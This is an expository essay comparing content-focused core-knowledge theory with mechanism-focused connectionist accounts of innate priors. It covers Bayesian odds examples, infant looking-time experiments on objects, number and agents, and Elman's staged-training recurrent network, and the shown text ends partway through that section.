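# Core knowledge and core ingredients: two approaches to innate priors in cognitive science and AI

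## What is an innate prior, and what separates content from mechanism?

An innate prior is anything a learner has before experience that makes it favour some conclusions over others. Psychologists are interested in innate priors because children learn so much from so little. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke notes in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) that children acquire a language and a commonsense understanding of places, objects and people in their first six years, with very little explicit teaching. AI researchers choose a network's innate priors when they design what it has before its first training example.

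Researchers describe a starting state in two broad ways. A content-focused account describes what it represents, for example that an object still exists when something hides it. A mechanism-focused account describes how it constrains learning: the wiring of the brain or network, the rule by which its connections change, the input it receives, and the schedule on which its parts mature. Many researchers use both descriptions, so the labels mark a difference of emphasis rather than two organised schools.

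### Why every learner needs a bias

Any finite set of observations fits more than one conclusion. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A learner has to guess a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. There are $19^{16}$ rules, about 288 quintillion, that agree with these observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but one of these rules takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, and it gives 9. It fits the observations because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. A learner that began by treating all rules as equally likely would memorise the three observations but generalise nothing from them, and would still give each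 answer for 0 a chance of 1 in 19.

An infant's starting assumptions may well come from natural selection, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that selection also needs an initial preference for some rules over others. They imagine a population of creatures, each with one of these rules wired in. Each day, a creature dies if its rule gives the wrong answer for that day's number. After three days, every survivor's rule has given the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. If the first generation was an even sample of all possible rules, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection favours good guessers only if the original population already leaned towards some rules, as it plausibly did in real biology, where simple molecular machinery computes some functions more readily than others.

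In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one solution over others that also fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule some solutions out, from soft preferences, which penalise some solutions but keep all of them available. A convolutional network, a common design for images, has a hard restriction: it applies the same small filter at every position, so it must process a cup the same way on the left of a picture as on the right. To illustrate a soft preference, Wilson fits curves with a formula that includes high powers of x but penalises higher powers more. The program draws a straight line unless a bend fits the data much better. Wilson favours soft preferences because a hard restriction does harm wherever the world doesn't match it.

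### Starting odds and strength of evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a rational learner should revise its confidence as data arrive. For a hypothesis H and an observation d, the rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid d)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid d)} = \frac{P(d\mid H)}{P(d\mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, or how strongly the learner favoured H before the observation. The fraction next to it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next observation.

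Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, illustrates the rule with two bags of jellybeans. One holds four beans, two of them yellow, and the other holds two beans, both yellow. A friend who is equally likely to choose either bag draws a yellow bean. The all-yellow bag always yields a yellow bean, while the mixed bag does so half the time, so the draw doubles the odds that the friend chose the all-yellow bag from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 66.7%. If the friend puts the bean back each time and draws yellow twice more from the same bag, the odds reach 8:1, or 88.9%.

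The same arithmetic applies to an infant who has yet to settle whether hidden objects persist. Suppose that a toy rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the far side, and that this sight is twice as probable if hidden objects persist as if they do not. Each such observation doubles the odds. Suppose also that the learner counts as knowing the fact once the odds reach 99 to 1. (The numbers are invented, and real observations would not all carry equal weight.) Here are three learners that differ only in what they start with:

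| Learner | Starting odds | Each observation multiplies the odds by | Odds after 3 observations | Odds after 4 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 to 1 | 2 | 8 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 7 |
| With a head start | 9 to 1 | 2 | 72 to 1 | 144 to 1 | 4 |
| With better tracking | 1 to 1 | 4 | 64 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 4 |

The plain learner reaches 64 to 1 after six observations and passes the mark on the seventh, at 128 to 1. The learner with a head start favours persistence before it has seen anything, so it has built-in content. The learner with better tracking starts with no expectation about hidden objects but has a better mechanism. It follows the toy closely enough to predict where and when the toy should reappear. A match is therefore harder to attribute to chance, and the learner gains more evidence from each observation. The last two learners both pass the mark in four observations,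 so an experimenter who knew only how quickly they learned could not tell them apart.

Other measurements would distinguish a head start from better tracking. If the required odds rise to 999,999 to 1, the plain learner needs 20 observations, the learner with a head start 17 and the learner with better tracking 10. The head start saves about three observations whatever odds are required, while better tracking roughly halves the number needed. The head start becomes a handicap in an artificial world where hidden objects do vanish and the evidence is equally strong in the opposite direction. To reach 99 to 1 against persistence, the learner with a head start needs ten observations, three more than the plain learner, while the learner with better tracking still needs four. This is why controlled rearing, in which an experimenter fully specifies what a young animal or a model experiences, is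 valuable.

The example also shows that "innate prior" is a broader term than the prior in Bayes' rule. According to the entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, prior probabilities capture every factor other than the data that leads someone to favour a hypothesis. That holds for learners that interpret the data in the same way. But the learner with better tracking has the same prior odds as the plain learner and a different likelihood ratio, and this advantage is also part of its starting state.

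### How psychologists detect an expectation

Infants cannot say how likely they think an event is, so psychologists look for signs of surprise. In a violation-of-expectation test, the experimenter shows infants a possible event and an impossible one and compares their responses, usually by how long they look. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes a classic experiment that Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published in 1985. Infants of about five months watched a screen lying flat rotate through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a block where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped against the block. In the impossible event, the experimenters secretly removed the block and the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through it. The infants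 looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the same movement. For an AI model, the counterpart of looking time is prediction error, the difference between what the model predicted and what came next. Both tests can reveal an expectation, but neither shows where it came from. Five-month-old infants, for example, have already had time to learn.

### What "innate" and "domain-specific" mean

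Philosophers still disagree about what "innate" means, as Mallon and Weinberg observe. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, finds three senses in use. Some writers call a trait innate if no adequate theory in cognitive science can explain how people acquire it. Others call a trait innate if it develops in much the same way across a range of environments. Still others reserve the word for traits whose acquisition only natural selection can explain.

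These senses matter because a trait that looks innate may turn out to be flexible. People interpret shading as though light came from above, and researchers have often cited this as a standard example of an innate prior. In one experiment that Colombo reviews, chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as though light came from above, which suggests a rigid trait. But in human adults, feedback from touch shifted the assumed light source towards the side, and the change carried over to a different task. Children take years to give the assumption its full weight. Colombo adds that a learner with only very general built-in assumptions could learn this one from ordinary scenes. A Bayesian prior is what a learner believes before the next batch of data, and that belief may itself have been learned from earlier data.

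A looser sense of "innate" is more useful for comparing infants with machines. Elman (1999) calls an outcome innate when constraints in the learner significantly limit it, given the inputs the environment can be expected to provide. Under this definition, experience can help produce an innate outcome.

Domain specificity is a separate property. A domain-specific mechanism or body of knowledge applies to one subject, such as grammar, faces or solid objects, while a domain-general one applies to many. The two can combine, since a general-purpose reasoner might draw on innate knowledge that concerns only language. Specialisation in an adult does not prove specialisation at birth. *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is ‘Innate’?* (Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes domain-specific systems from domain-relevant ones, which merely suit one kind of input better than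 others. For example, a network with feedback connections suits sequences, and therefore speech, although it can process other things. If it is given speech to process, it gradually becomes specialised for it.

### Mechanism and content

*Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996) is mainly about that gap between the starting state and the outcome. Elman and his colleagues were connectionists, researchers who model the mind with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Above all, they insisted on separating the mechanisms of innateness from its content. For example, the statement that humans have a special ability with language describes content. It leaves open which mechanism produces the ability, and that mechanism need not be specific to language.

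Elman and colleagues sorted the possible mechanisms into three levels. Representational constraints fix the detailed connections between neurons, architectural constraints fix the kinds of cell and the general layout, and timing constraints fix when each part develops. The researchers took knowledge to be a specific pattern of connections, so for them only representational constraints could amount to innate knowledge. Research on vertebrate brain development persuaded them that genes very probably do not specify connections in the cortex in such detail, and they concluded that higher-level knowledge is probably not innate.

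The argument depends on that definition of knowledge. The philosopher Andy Clark objected that nobody had shown that innate knowledge must consist of pre-set connections, and proposed a continuum between innate representations and innate architecture. In reply, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues defended a basic difference between "knowing something a priori and having the tools with which to discover something". They conceded that the difference would blur in one case, where a network starts with random connections but settles into the same final pattern whatever input it receives, because experience would then only trigger an outcome already fixed. They knew of no cortical system for higher cognition that developed this way, and asked Clark for an example.

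Convolution lends some support to Clark's point. It is an architectural constraint, but it builds in the assumption that an object's appearance does not depend on its position in the image. An engineer can accurately describe the same network by its filters or by that assumption, so some starting states will fit a content-focused and a mechanism-focused account equally well. The distinction is most useful in cases like the odds example, where a learner with an opinion and a learner with a better tool would behave differently in an unusual environment. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) still uses the distinction, separating innate learning machinery from innate content.

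### Two phrases with "core" in them

The term "core knowledge" comes from developmental psychology. In 1994, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke wrote that human reasoning is "guided by a collection of innate domain-specific systems of ...". Elman and colleagues quoted this passage as a manifesto for the view they opposed. Carey and Spelke (1996) used the term in the title of *Science and Core Knowledge*. The term now refers to Spelke's theory that infants have at least six early systems for representing things such as objects, places and agents.

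The term "core ingredients" comes from AI. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used it for the capacities they thought a machine would need to learn as people do. Their list includes both content (an early grasp of physics and psychology) and mechanism (ways of learning, such as building causal models). They declined to say that every item is innate. They cared that a capacity is present early enough to help with later learning, whether or not the child had to learn it first, so an engineer could accept the whole list and still reject core knowledge as an account of newborns.

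### Why neither side believes in a blank slate

Perfors argues that the idea of a learner with nothing built in is incoherent. Every learner has a space of hypotheses it can represent, just as an English typewriter with endless paper can produce *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer painting or a poem in Russian. Learning means finding and testing hypotheses within that space. If some process could add new hypotheses, it would define a larger space, and that space would be built in too. Even Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared the child's mind to a notebook with many blank sheets, thought it had some mechanism, though "rather little" (quoted by Lake and colleagues).

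Both sides of the dispute accept that some structure is innate. Elman and colleagues call the blank-slate approach doomed and point out that every connectionist model has prior constraints of some sort. On the other side, Spelke presents core knowledge as what lets children learn fast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, gives the example of learned taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill soon after tasting something avoids that taste for a long time. The animal has to learn which taste to avoid, but it does so with innate machinery that serves only this kind of learning. According to Colombo, nativists and empiricists agree that there is innate structure but differ over its character, with empiricists positing a few general-purpose mechanisms and nativists positing many domain-specific mechanisms or bodies of knowledge.

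Some empiricists claim an advantage before any evidence is considered. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that empiricism is simpler because it needs only one source of knowledge, whereas nativists, who already accept that children learn, need two. Cain traces this argument to John Locke. He replies that specialised parts are normal in biology. The body has distinct organs for distinct tasks, and spiders do not learn to spin webs, so a mind without specialised parts would be an exception. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, likewise reject any presumption in favour of either side, although they think the existing evidence favours nativism. Their approach seems sounder, since simplicity does not clearly favour either view.

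In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a more practical objection to core-knowledge theory. They praise Spelke's compilation of the evidence but object that she treats core knowledge as simply the innate product of evolution, and so never explains the developmental steps that produce it. Their objection does not challenge her description of what infants know, but it means that even a correct list of an infant's first expectations would not explain how a brain comes to have them.

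## What do core-knowledge theorists say infants start with?

Spelke's *What Babies Know* (2022) gives the most detailed list of an infant's first expectations. It begins by contrasting two kinds of animal learning. A chick learns to recognise its mother very quickly, but the same process cannot teach it the way home. Pavlov's dogs could learn that an arbitrary sound meant food, but only slowly. Children learn both quickly and flexibly. Spelke argues that this is because they start with at least six cognitive systems that humans share with other animals, and because they can learn a language, which lets them combine the concepts those systems supply.

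The table follows Spelke's summary of the six systems. The last column lists infants' failures, which matter as much to the theory as their successes.

| System | What infants represent | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together and move on continuous paths | At 10 months, infants who see a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from behind one screen do not expect to find two objects there |
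| Places | The distances and directions of the surfaces around them | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall when they work out which way they are facing |
| Number | The approximate size of a set, seen or heard | Newborns distinguish 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Forms | The shapes and uses of kinds of thing, perhaps especially plants | Researchers have studied this system least |
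| Agents | Beings that cause changes and pursue goals efficiently | Young infants show little understanding of cooperation or giving |
| Social beings | Individuals who share feelings and attention and form lasting bonds | Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

Core-knowledge theorists have changed their list of core systems over time. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, described four, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and saw hints of a fifth for telling members of one's own group from outsiders.

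According to Spelke, all six systems work from birth and stay the same throughout life. They operate automatically and unconsciously whenever a person attends to something in their domain. For example, many adults who lose their bearings in a bare rectangular room say they are guessing which corner holds a hidden object, yet they search only the corners with the right geometry. The systems' content is abstract, so the object system applies to a grape as well as to a car. Where researchers have looked, they have found the same systems in other animals. Spelke places core knowledge between perception and belief because it is automatic, as seeing is, but concerns things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object that nothing has touched.

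She also argues that these marks tend to occur together. A system inherited from a distant ancestor has to be useful to descendants living in very different places, so its content is likely to be abstract. It is also likely to run automatically, because otherwise brain systems that evolved later could interfere with it.

### Three principles about objects

According to Kinzler and Spelke, three principles govern how infants represent objects. Cohesion means an object moves as a connected, bounded whole. Continuity means it moves on a connected, unobstructed path. Contact means objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch. Continuity implies that an object still exists while it is out of sight, because its path is connected, and that it cannot pass through another solid object, because its path is unobstructed.

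Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested how infants decide what belongs to a single object. They showed 16 infants of about four months a rod moving from side to side, with its middle hidden behind a block, until the infants' looking time had fallen by at least half. They then removed the block and showed the infants a complete rod and a broken one, with a gap where the block had been. Infants usually look longer at things that seem new, so if they had seen the two visible ends as parts of one rod, they should have looked longer at the broken rod. A comparison group of 16 first saw a display in which only the top of the rod moved, which adults do not see as one object. A second experiment used a stationary rod, with two control groups that saw a complete or a broken rod in full view. The table shows how much looking time rose, in seconds, from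 the last trial with the first display to the first trial with each test rod.

| What each group of 16 infants saw first | Rise for the complete rod | Rise for the broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Stationary rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Stationary complete rod, in full view | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Stationary broken rod, in full view | 2.1 | −2.0 |

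When the rod moved, the infants treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new. When it stood still, they had no preference, although its ends were the same colour and lined up with each other. The control groups show that infants of this age can tell the two stationary test rods apart. In a third experiment, with 32 infants, those who had seen the stationary rod behind the block looked longer at two pieces with a gap wider than the block than at a complete rod. They had therefore noticed the visible ends but, like adults looking at a closed box, seem to have had no definite impression of what was hidden.

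Infants' failure to complete the stationary rod counts against the Gestalt psychologists' view that people naturally see the simplest and most regular shape. A more modest explanation, that infants merely respond to matching movements in the image on the retina, is unlikely given a follow-up that Spelke describes. The experimenters moved the infants in a chair, so that a moving rod could keep a fixed position in their field of view and a stationary one could appear to shift. Infants perceived a connected rod only when the rod itself moved through the room.

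However, four-month-olds have had four months of visual experience. Newborns perceive the complete rod only if it jumps rapidly from place to place, a type of motion that Spelke associates with the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex. In a commentary on her book, Giorgio Vallortigara argues that the ability is present at birth but that human newborns' perception of smooth motion is still immature. Learning could also explain why infants later succeed with smooth motion. The newborns' success makes it unlikely that learning supplies the whole ability, but learning may still extend it.

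Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested continuity with the drawbridge-like screen. The impossible event repeated the full swing that the 21 infants had already seen, while the possible event, in which the screen stopped at 120 degrees, was a new movement, so a preference for novelty alone would have favored the possible event. The infants strongly preferred the impossible event (p = 0.0004), even though the screen hid the box for about 10 seconds of each 12-second cycle.

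To test whether infants simply like bigger movements, the researchers showed another 22 infants the same two movements with the box standing to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants had no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the larger swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers did not report a direct test of the difference between the two experiments. But in the main experiment, the preference for the larger swing appeared on all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first, so a liking for bigger movements can explain only a small part of it.

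The result challenged Jean Piaget's view that infants do not believe hidden objects still exist until about nine months, when they begin to lift a cloth to find a toy. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that younger infants know the toy is there but cannot yet combine uncovering it with grasping it.

Critics still doubt how much looking times can show. In their commentary on Spelke's book, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler accuse her of inferring too much from limited behaviour. Spelke replies that looking is a form of exploration, guided by what infants know, and that studies of reaching support all the findings about objects that she cites. Agreement between two different measures makes it less likely that the findings reflect a quirk of looking.

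Some experiments on continuous motion have failed to replicate when infants watched videos instead of real objects. Spelke thinks this is probably because video editing breaks continuity, as when a film cuts from one camera angle to another. This would be easy to check by testing infants who have seen little video. If experience with screens does weaken the expectation that objects move continuously, she will have to explain why infants' responses change with experience if they come from a core system that never changes.

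### Could infants learn these principles?

Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, argues that knowledge begins early and is partly innate. Her best-known argument for this, which does not depend on testing newborns, starts from the premise that a child can learn how objects behave only by observing objects. The light that reaches the eye is not divided into objects, so the child must divide up the scene using assumptions about what an object is. The assumptions infants use are the same principles that describe how objects behave, so a child without these principles could not pick out the objects needed to learn them.

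Scenes do not come already divided into objects. As Spelke (1990) points out, ordinary objects rest on and beside one another, partly hide one another, and go in and out of view. Any mechanism that picks out objects therefore has to find the boundary between two that touch, fill in the shape of one that is partly hidden, and keep track of one that goes out of view.

There is also good evidence that four-month-old infants divide scenes by movement. They fail to complete stationary rods, triangles, spheres and cubes. But this evidence doesn't rule out that they learned to divide scenes this way from earlier experience.

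The claim that children can learn about objects only by observing objects is much weaker. A learner could begin with smaller units, such as patches of colour and edges. It might notice that patches that have moved together usually keep moving together, and that a patch that vanishes at an edge often reappears on the other side. Groupings that correspond to objects could emerge from many such regularities. Elman and colleagues favoured explanations in which structure develops through this kind of learning. It is an empirical question whether a learner can get from patches to objects, and how much experience it would need.

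Even if children must be able to pick out objects before they can learn about them, it does not follow that they need all three principles. An infant who started with only the rule that surfaces which move together belong together could pick out a rolling ball from the floor. The infant could then observe that objects such as balls and cups do not pass through each other and that they move when something hits them. The argument therefore supports innate cohesion better than it supports innate solidity or contact. Its support for innate continuity is intermediate. Keeping track of a ball that rolls behind a sofa requires some assumption about hidden objects, but an infant who only notices that a similar ball usually comes out the other side already has evidence that the ball persisted.

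Infants seem to add expectations to those they already have. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found in *Early knowledge of object motion* that infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path (continuity), as younger infants had in earlier experiments. Infants of 4 and 6 months gave no sign of expecting the object to move smoothly (inertia). Spelke takes continuity to be core knowledge and inertia to be a later addition. This order fits her theory, but it would also appear if infants learned both principles and found continuity easier.

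### How limits identify a system

Psychologists cannot observe a core system directly, so they look for its characteristic errors. Kinzler and Spelke call these signature limits. If infants, adults and monkeys all show the same unusual pattern of errors, they probably share the system that produces it.

Number has the clearest signature. People who judge the size of a set without counting make larger errors for larger sets, and the spread of their errors grows in proportion to the number. If the estimate of a set of n items has standard deviation wn, where w measures the person's imprecision, then the ease of telling a from a larger number b is

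$$d = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{(wa)^2+(wb)^2}} = \frac{r-1}{w\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad r=\frac{b}{a}$$

Only the ratio r appears in the final expression, so telling 4 from 8 should be as hard as telling 8 from 16 (d = 0.45/w in both cases). Telling 12 from 16 should be much harder (0.20/w), even though 12 and 16 differ by four, as 4 and 8 do. Telling 4 from 12 should be the easiest of the four (0.63/w).

In a 2009 experiment, Véronique Izard and colleagues found such a limit at birth. As Spelke describes it, newborns heard sequences of a fixed number of syllables while looking at pictures of objects. They looked longer at pictures whose number of objects matched the number of syllables when the choice was between 4 and 12, but not when it was between 4 and 8. By six months, infants can distinguish numbers in a ratio of two to one. Because the newborns had to match sounds with pictures, they could not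 have relied on a purely visual property such as the area the objects covered.

The infants might still have responded to a general sense of "more", which a longer sequence could also give them. A 2023 experiment by Gennari and colleagues, which Spelke discusses in her reply to commentators, tested this by recording electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds. The researchers trained a program to tell from these recordings whether a resting or sleeping infant had just heard 4 tones or 12, and they chose the sequences so that length gave no clue. The program then worked, without further training, on recordings made while the same infants were awake and looking at pictures. The infants' brain responses to number were also independent of their responses to duration.

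People respond differently to small sets than to large ones. Infants can keep track of about three objects at once, and adults three or four. When adults look at one, two or three dots, their brain response grows with the number of dots but is not sensitive to a change in number from one picture to the next. With 8, 16 or 24 dots, the pattern reverses. Infants show the same contrast. Spelke concludes that people represent small sets as individual objects and large ones as groups, and that these two ways of attending compete.

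The ratio limit also appears among the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers beyond three. All this is good evidence that infants and adults share some way of estimating number, but it is less clear where the limit comes from. In her reply, Spelke withdraws the name "approximate number system" for the core system, because the errors might arise in perception, memory or the planning of actions. If so, the core system could be exact, and the ratio limit would come from these other processes. A shared limit would then be weaker evidence of a shared core system.

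### Agents and helpers

The earliest evidence about agents comes from slightly older infants. In a 2019 experiment by Liu, Brooks and Spelke, three-month-olds repeatedly watched a person reach over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up on contact. Once the infants' interest had declined, the experimenters removed the barrier. Spelke reports that the infants then looked longer when the person's hand took the same roundabout path, which no longer had a purpose. They had seen that movement many times, so novelty cannot explain the result. The preference disappeared when the researchers altered the videos so that the object lit up without being touched. The movement was the same in both versions, so a liking for curved movements cannot explain the preference either.

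The infants seem to expect efficient action from someone who causes an effect. But three-month-olds have spent many hours watching people reach for things, so this experiment supports an innate system less strongly than the studies of newborns do. Spelke's case for innateness here depends more on how abstract the expectation is. If infants were simply learning the habits of the people around them, they would assume by three months that people reach for objects rather than places. They do not yet assume this, though they quickly learn a particular person's goal when they see suitable evidence.

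Researchers disagree more about whether infants also evaluate other people's behaviour. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants who watched a character struggle up a hill preferred a character who helped it over one who got in its way. ManyBabies 4, a later replication that many laboratories ran using the same plan, found no reliable preference for the helper.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that infants are born with a moral sense. It is much less of a problem for Spelke's theory, because she had already declined to treat helping as core knowledge. In her 2024 reply to Hamlin, who defends early social evaluation, she suggests that infants may reach for the helper because its action ended a series of failures and made something new happen. She adds that pushing someone uphill is kind if the aim is to help and selfish if the aim is to clear the path. The movement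 looks the same either way, so a system that builds on perception could not easily tell the two apart. She thinks moral evaluation is learned. The replication is still a reason to be cautious about other findings in this field, because many of the classic experiments, including those on the rod, had only about 16 infants in each group.

### What makes a system "core"?

Some commentators doubt that Spelke's systems form a distinct kind, because other early abilities share nearly all their features. One is categorical perception, which leads people to hear a gradual change from one speech sound to another as a sudden switch. It is automatic, helps infants learn, and is found in one-month-olds and macaques. Spelke accepts that minds need such abilities but gives them a different role. Categorical perception makes processing more efficient in many domains, while a core system supplies knowledge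 about one. This is a reasonable way to use the word "core", but it means that being early, automatic and shared with other animals is not enough to make an ability core knowledge. The classification depends mainly on whether the ability has domain-specific content.

Brian Scholl suggests that core systems may simply be part of perception. His research had earlier persuaded Spelke to give up the idea that infants reason about objects the way adults consciously reason about machines, because adults turned out to track objects automatically and with the same limits as infants. But she does not accept that core systems are just perception. She replies that finding the way to a distant place depends on memories of things out of sight and involves the hippocampus, a brain structure that researchers associate with memory and planning. Her reply is convincing for places but less convincing for objects,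 where she has the most evidence and where Scholl's account also fits best.

Researchers also disagree about whether core knowledge can change. Liu and Xu found that preschool children who answer questions about objects and agents can come to hold beliefs that conflict with it. Spelke replies that the beliefs change while the core system continues to operate beneath them. To test this, researchers need to measure the core system separately from belief, since otherwise they could explain any change they observe as a change in belief. Spelke hopes brain imaging will help. She suspects that the core systems lie in deep brain structures, but as far as she knows, nobody has recorded activity there while infants or chicks performed the relevant tasks.

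Spelke has also answered Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint that she never explains how core knowledge develops. They hold that researchers should treat all stimulation as potentially crucial to development until experiments rule it out. She calls this standard impossible because no experiment can remove every source of stimulation from a living animal. Her narrower test counts a system as innate if it already works the first time the infant gets usable information about the things it concerns, which allows for a long process of development beforehand. Spelke (1999) had made a related point against Elman and colleagues. She said they took evidence that genes do not lay out a finished structure in advance as evidence that children learn it, when it could develop in some third way.

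Before mice first see, waves of activity spread from the retina to the superior colliculus in patterns that resemble the light an animal sees as it moves. Spelke now guesses that similar activity before birth might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding, and so prepare the brain for its first real objects. No one has yet observed activity that simulates objects in this way.

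## How could constraints on learning produce the same abilities?

Spelke's guess about activity before birth is a proposal about mechanism. Elman and his colleagues had asked for such proposals in *Rethinking Innateness* because they thought calling a behaviour innate usually explained nothing about how it develops. In their view, genes constrain how a child learns, and these constraints combine with ordinary experience to produce much the same abilities in nearly every child.

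### Three levels at which genes could act

Elman and colleagues describe three levels of constraint, of which the representational level affects the outcome most directly. They divide the architectural level into constraints on single cells, on the layout of a region, and on the links between regions.

| Level | Example in a brain | Example in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The strength of each connection between particular cells in the cortex | Connection weights that a programmer sets before training |
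| Architecture of single units | The types of neuron and the chemical signals they use | The function that turns a unit's input into its output |
| Architecture of a region | The number of layers and the pattern of connections within them | The number of layers, and whether any of them feed back |
| Architecture of the whole | The pathway from the eye to the visual areas | Separate input channels for pictures and sounds |
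| Timing | When each region grows and prunes its connections | A schedule that adds units or memory during training |

Genes could lead an infant to expect a ball to reappear from behind a sofa in several ways. They could specify the exact connections that keep a "ball" signal active once the ball is out of sight. They could instead supply feedback loops, which let neural activity continue after the light that caused it is gone, and leave the infant to learn which signals are worth keeping. Or they could make memory grow slowly, so that the infant learns about brief disappearances before longer ones. Infants who developed in any of these ways might pass the same looking-time test at five months.

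### The argument against detailed wiring

Elman and colleagues' case against innate knowledge depends on the claim that genes do not specify the connections of the cortex in detail. This claim has good experimental support. Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound, and cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do. That would be surprising if genes had fixed the fine wiring of the auditory cortex for sound. The genome also seems too small to specify each connection in the cortex.

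The argument also assumes that higher-level knowledge, such as knowledge of grammar or physics, depends on the cortex. A core-knowledge theorist can reject that assumption more easily. Spelke suspects that the core systems lie in deep brain structures, and the flexibility of the cortex is little evidence of how genes wire those structures. If she is right, the argument still applies to grammar but doesn't address much of what she claims about objects and number.

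An inherited language disorder in a London family, known as the KE family, had seemed to offer a direct counterexample, but a fuller study found that it affected more than grammar. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that some members of the family had difficulty with the regular rules for plurals and past tenses but could still memorise irregular forms. Her contrast between regular and irregular past tenses rested on only four verbs, but reviewers and journalists soon wrote of a gene for grammar. Elman and colleagues contrast her report with the fuller study, published in 1995 by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and others. The affected relatives did worse than the unaffected ones on 12 of 13 language tests, and about 20 points worse on both verbal and nonverbal IQ. They also had difficulty with irregular verbs, and so much trouble moving their mouths and tongues that strangers could not understand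 some of them.

Everyone involved agreed that the disorder was genetic, but they disagreed over whether it was specific to grammar. The later data are strong evidence against that specificity, though they do not rule out a gene with such a specific effect.

Elman and colleagues also warn against concluding that an ability is innate because it depends on a particular area of the brain. Brain scans have found areas that respond to made-up words only if the words follow English spelling rules, and others that are active at particular points in a chess game. Nobody thinks evolution prepared the brain for English spelling or chess, so these areas must have become specialised through practice.

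Elman and colleagues still rejected the blank slate. They had to explain why mice and people develop differently, and they looked for the explanation in architecture and timing. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which do not acquire human language even when they are raised like humans. Language must therefore depend on some difference in the learner as well as on experience. Elman and colleagues thought this difference was probably a combination of many small constraints.

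### Timing and the case for starting small

The best-known argument for a timing constraint is in Elman's (1993) *Learning and development in neural networks*. Humans stay immature for an unusually long time, which is dangerous for them, and they learn most during that period. Elman proposed that immaturity helps them learn, and he tested the idea by training a network on a small artificial language.

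The language had 10 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a marker for the end of a sentence. Verbs agreed with their subjects in number. Some verbs required an object, some could take one and some could not. Nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", and those clauses could contain further relative clauses. To choose "see" over "sees" in that example, a speaker has to remember that the subject is "boys", not "dogs".

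Elman's network read one word at a time and predicted the next. Leaving out two small intermediate layers, its memory worked as follows:

$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current word, coded as a row of zeros with a single one, so the code contains no information about the word's meaning or grammatical category. $h_t$ is the activity of 70 internal units, and $f$ keeps each unit's activity between 0 and 1. The network learns the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ by reducing its prediction errors. Because $h_{t-1}$ feeds into $h_t$, the network can retain information about "boys" until it reaches the verb.

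When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes matched a main verb to a distant subject but made a mistake within a short relative clause, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". He then tried two gradual schedules, each with five phases.

| Phase | Staged input: sentences with relative clauses | Growing memory: words between memory resets |
|---|---|---|
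| 1 | None | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 to 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 to 6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 to 7 |
| 5 | 100% | No resets |

With staged input, the network went through 10,000 sentences five times in each phase. By the end it predicted well, even on new sentences. Elman measured how closely its predictions matched the actual frequencies of the next word. The average score was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match.

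But children hear complicated sentences from the beginning, so Elman regarded the growing-memory schedule as more realistic. In that simulation, he trained the network on the full language throughout but wiped its memory every few words by setting the units that carried $h_{t-1}$ to 0.5. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network eventually performed as well as it had with staged input.

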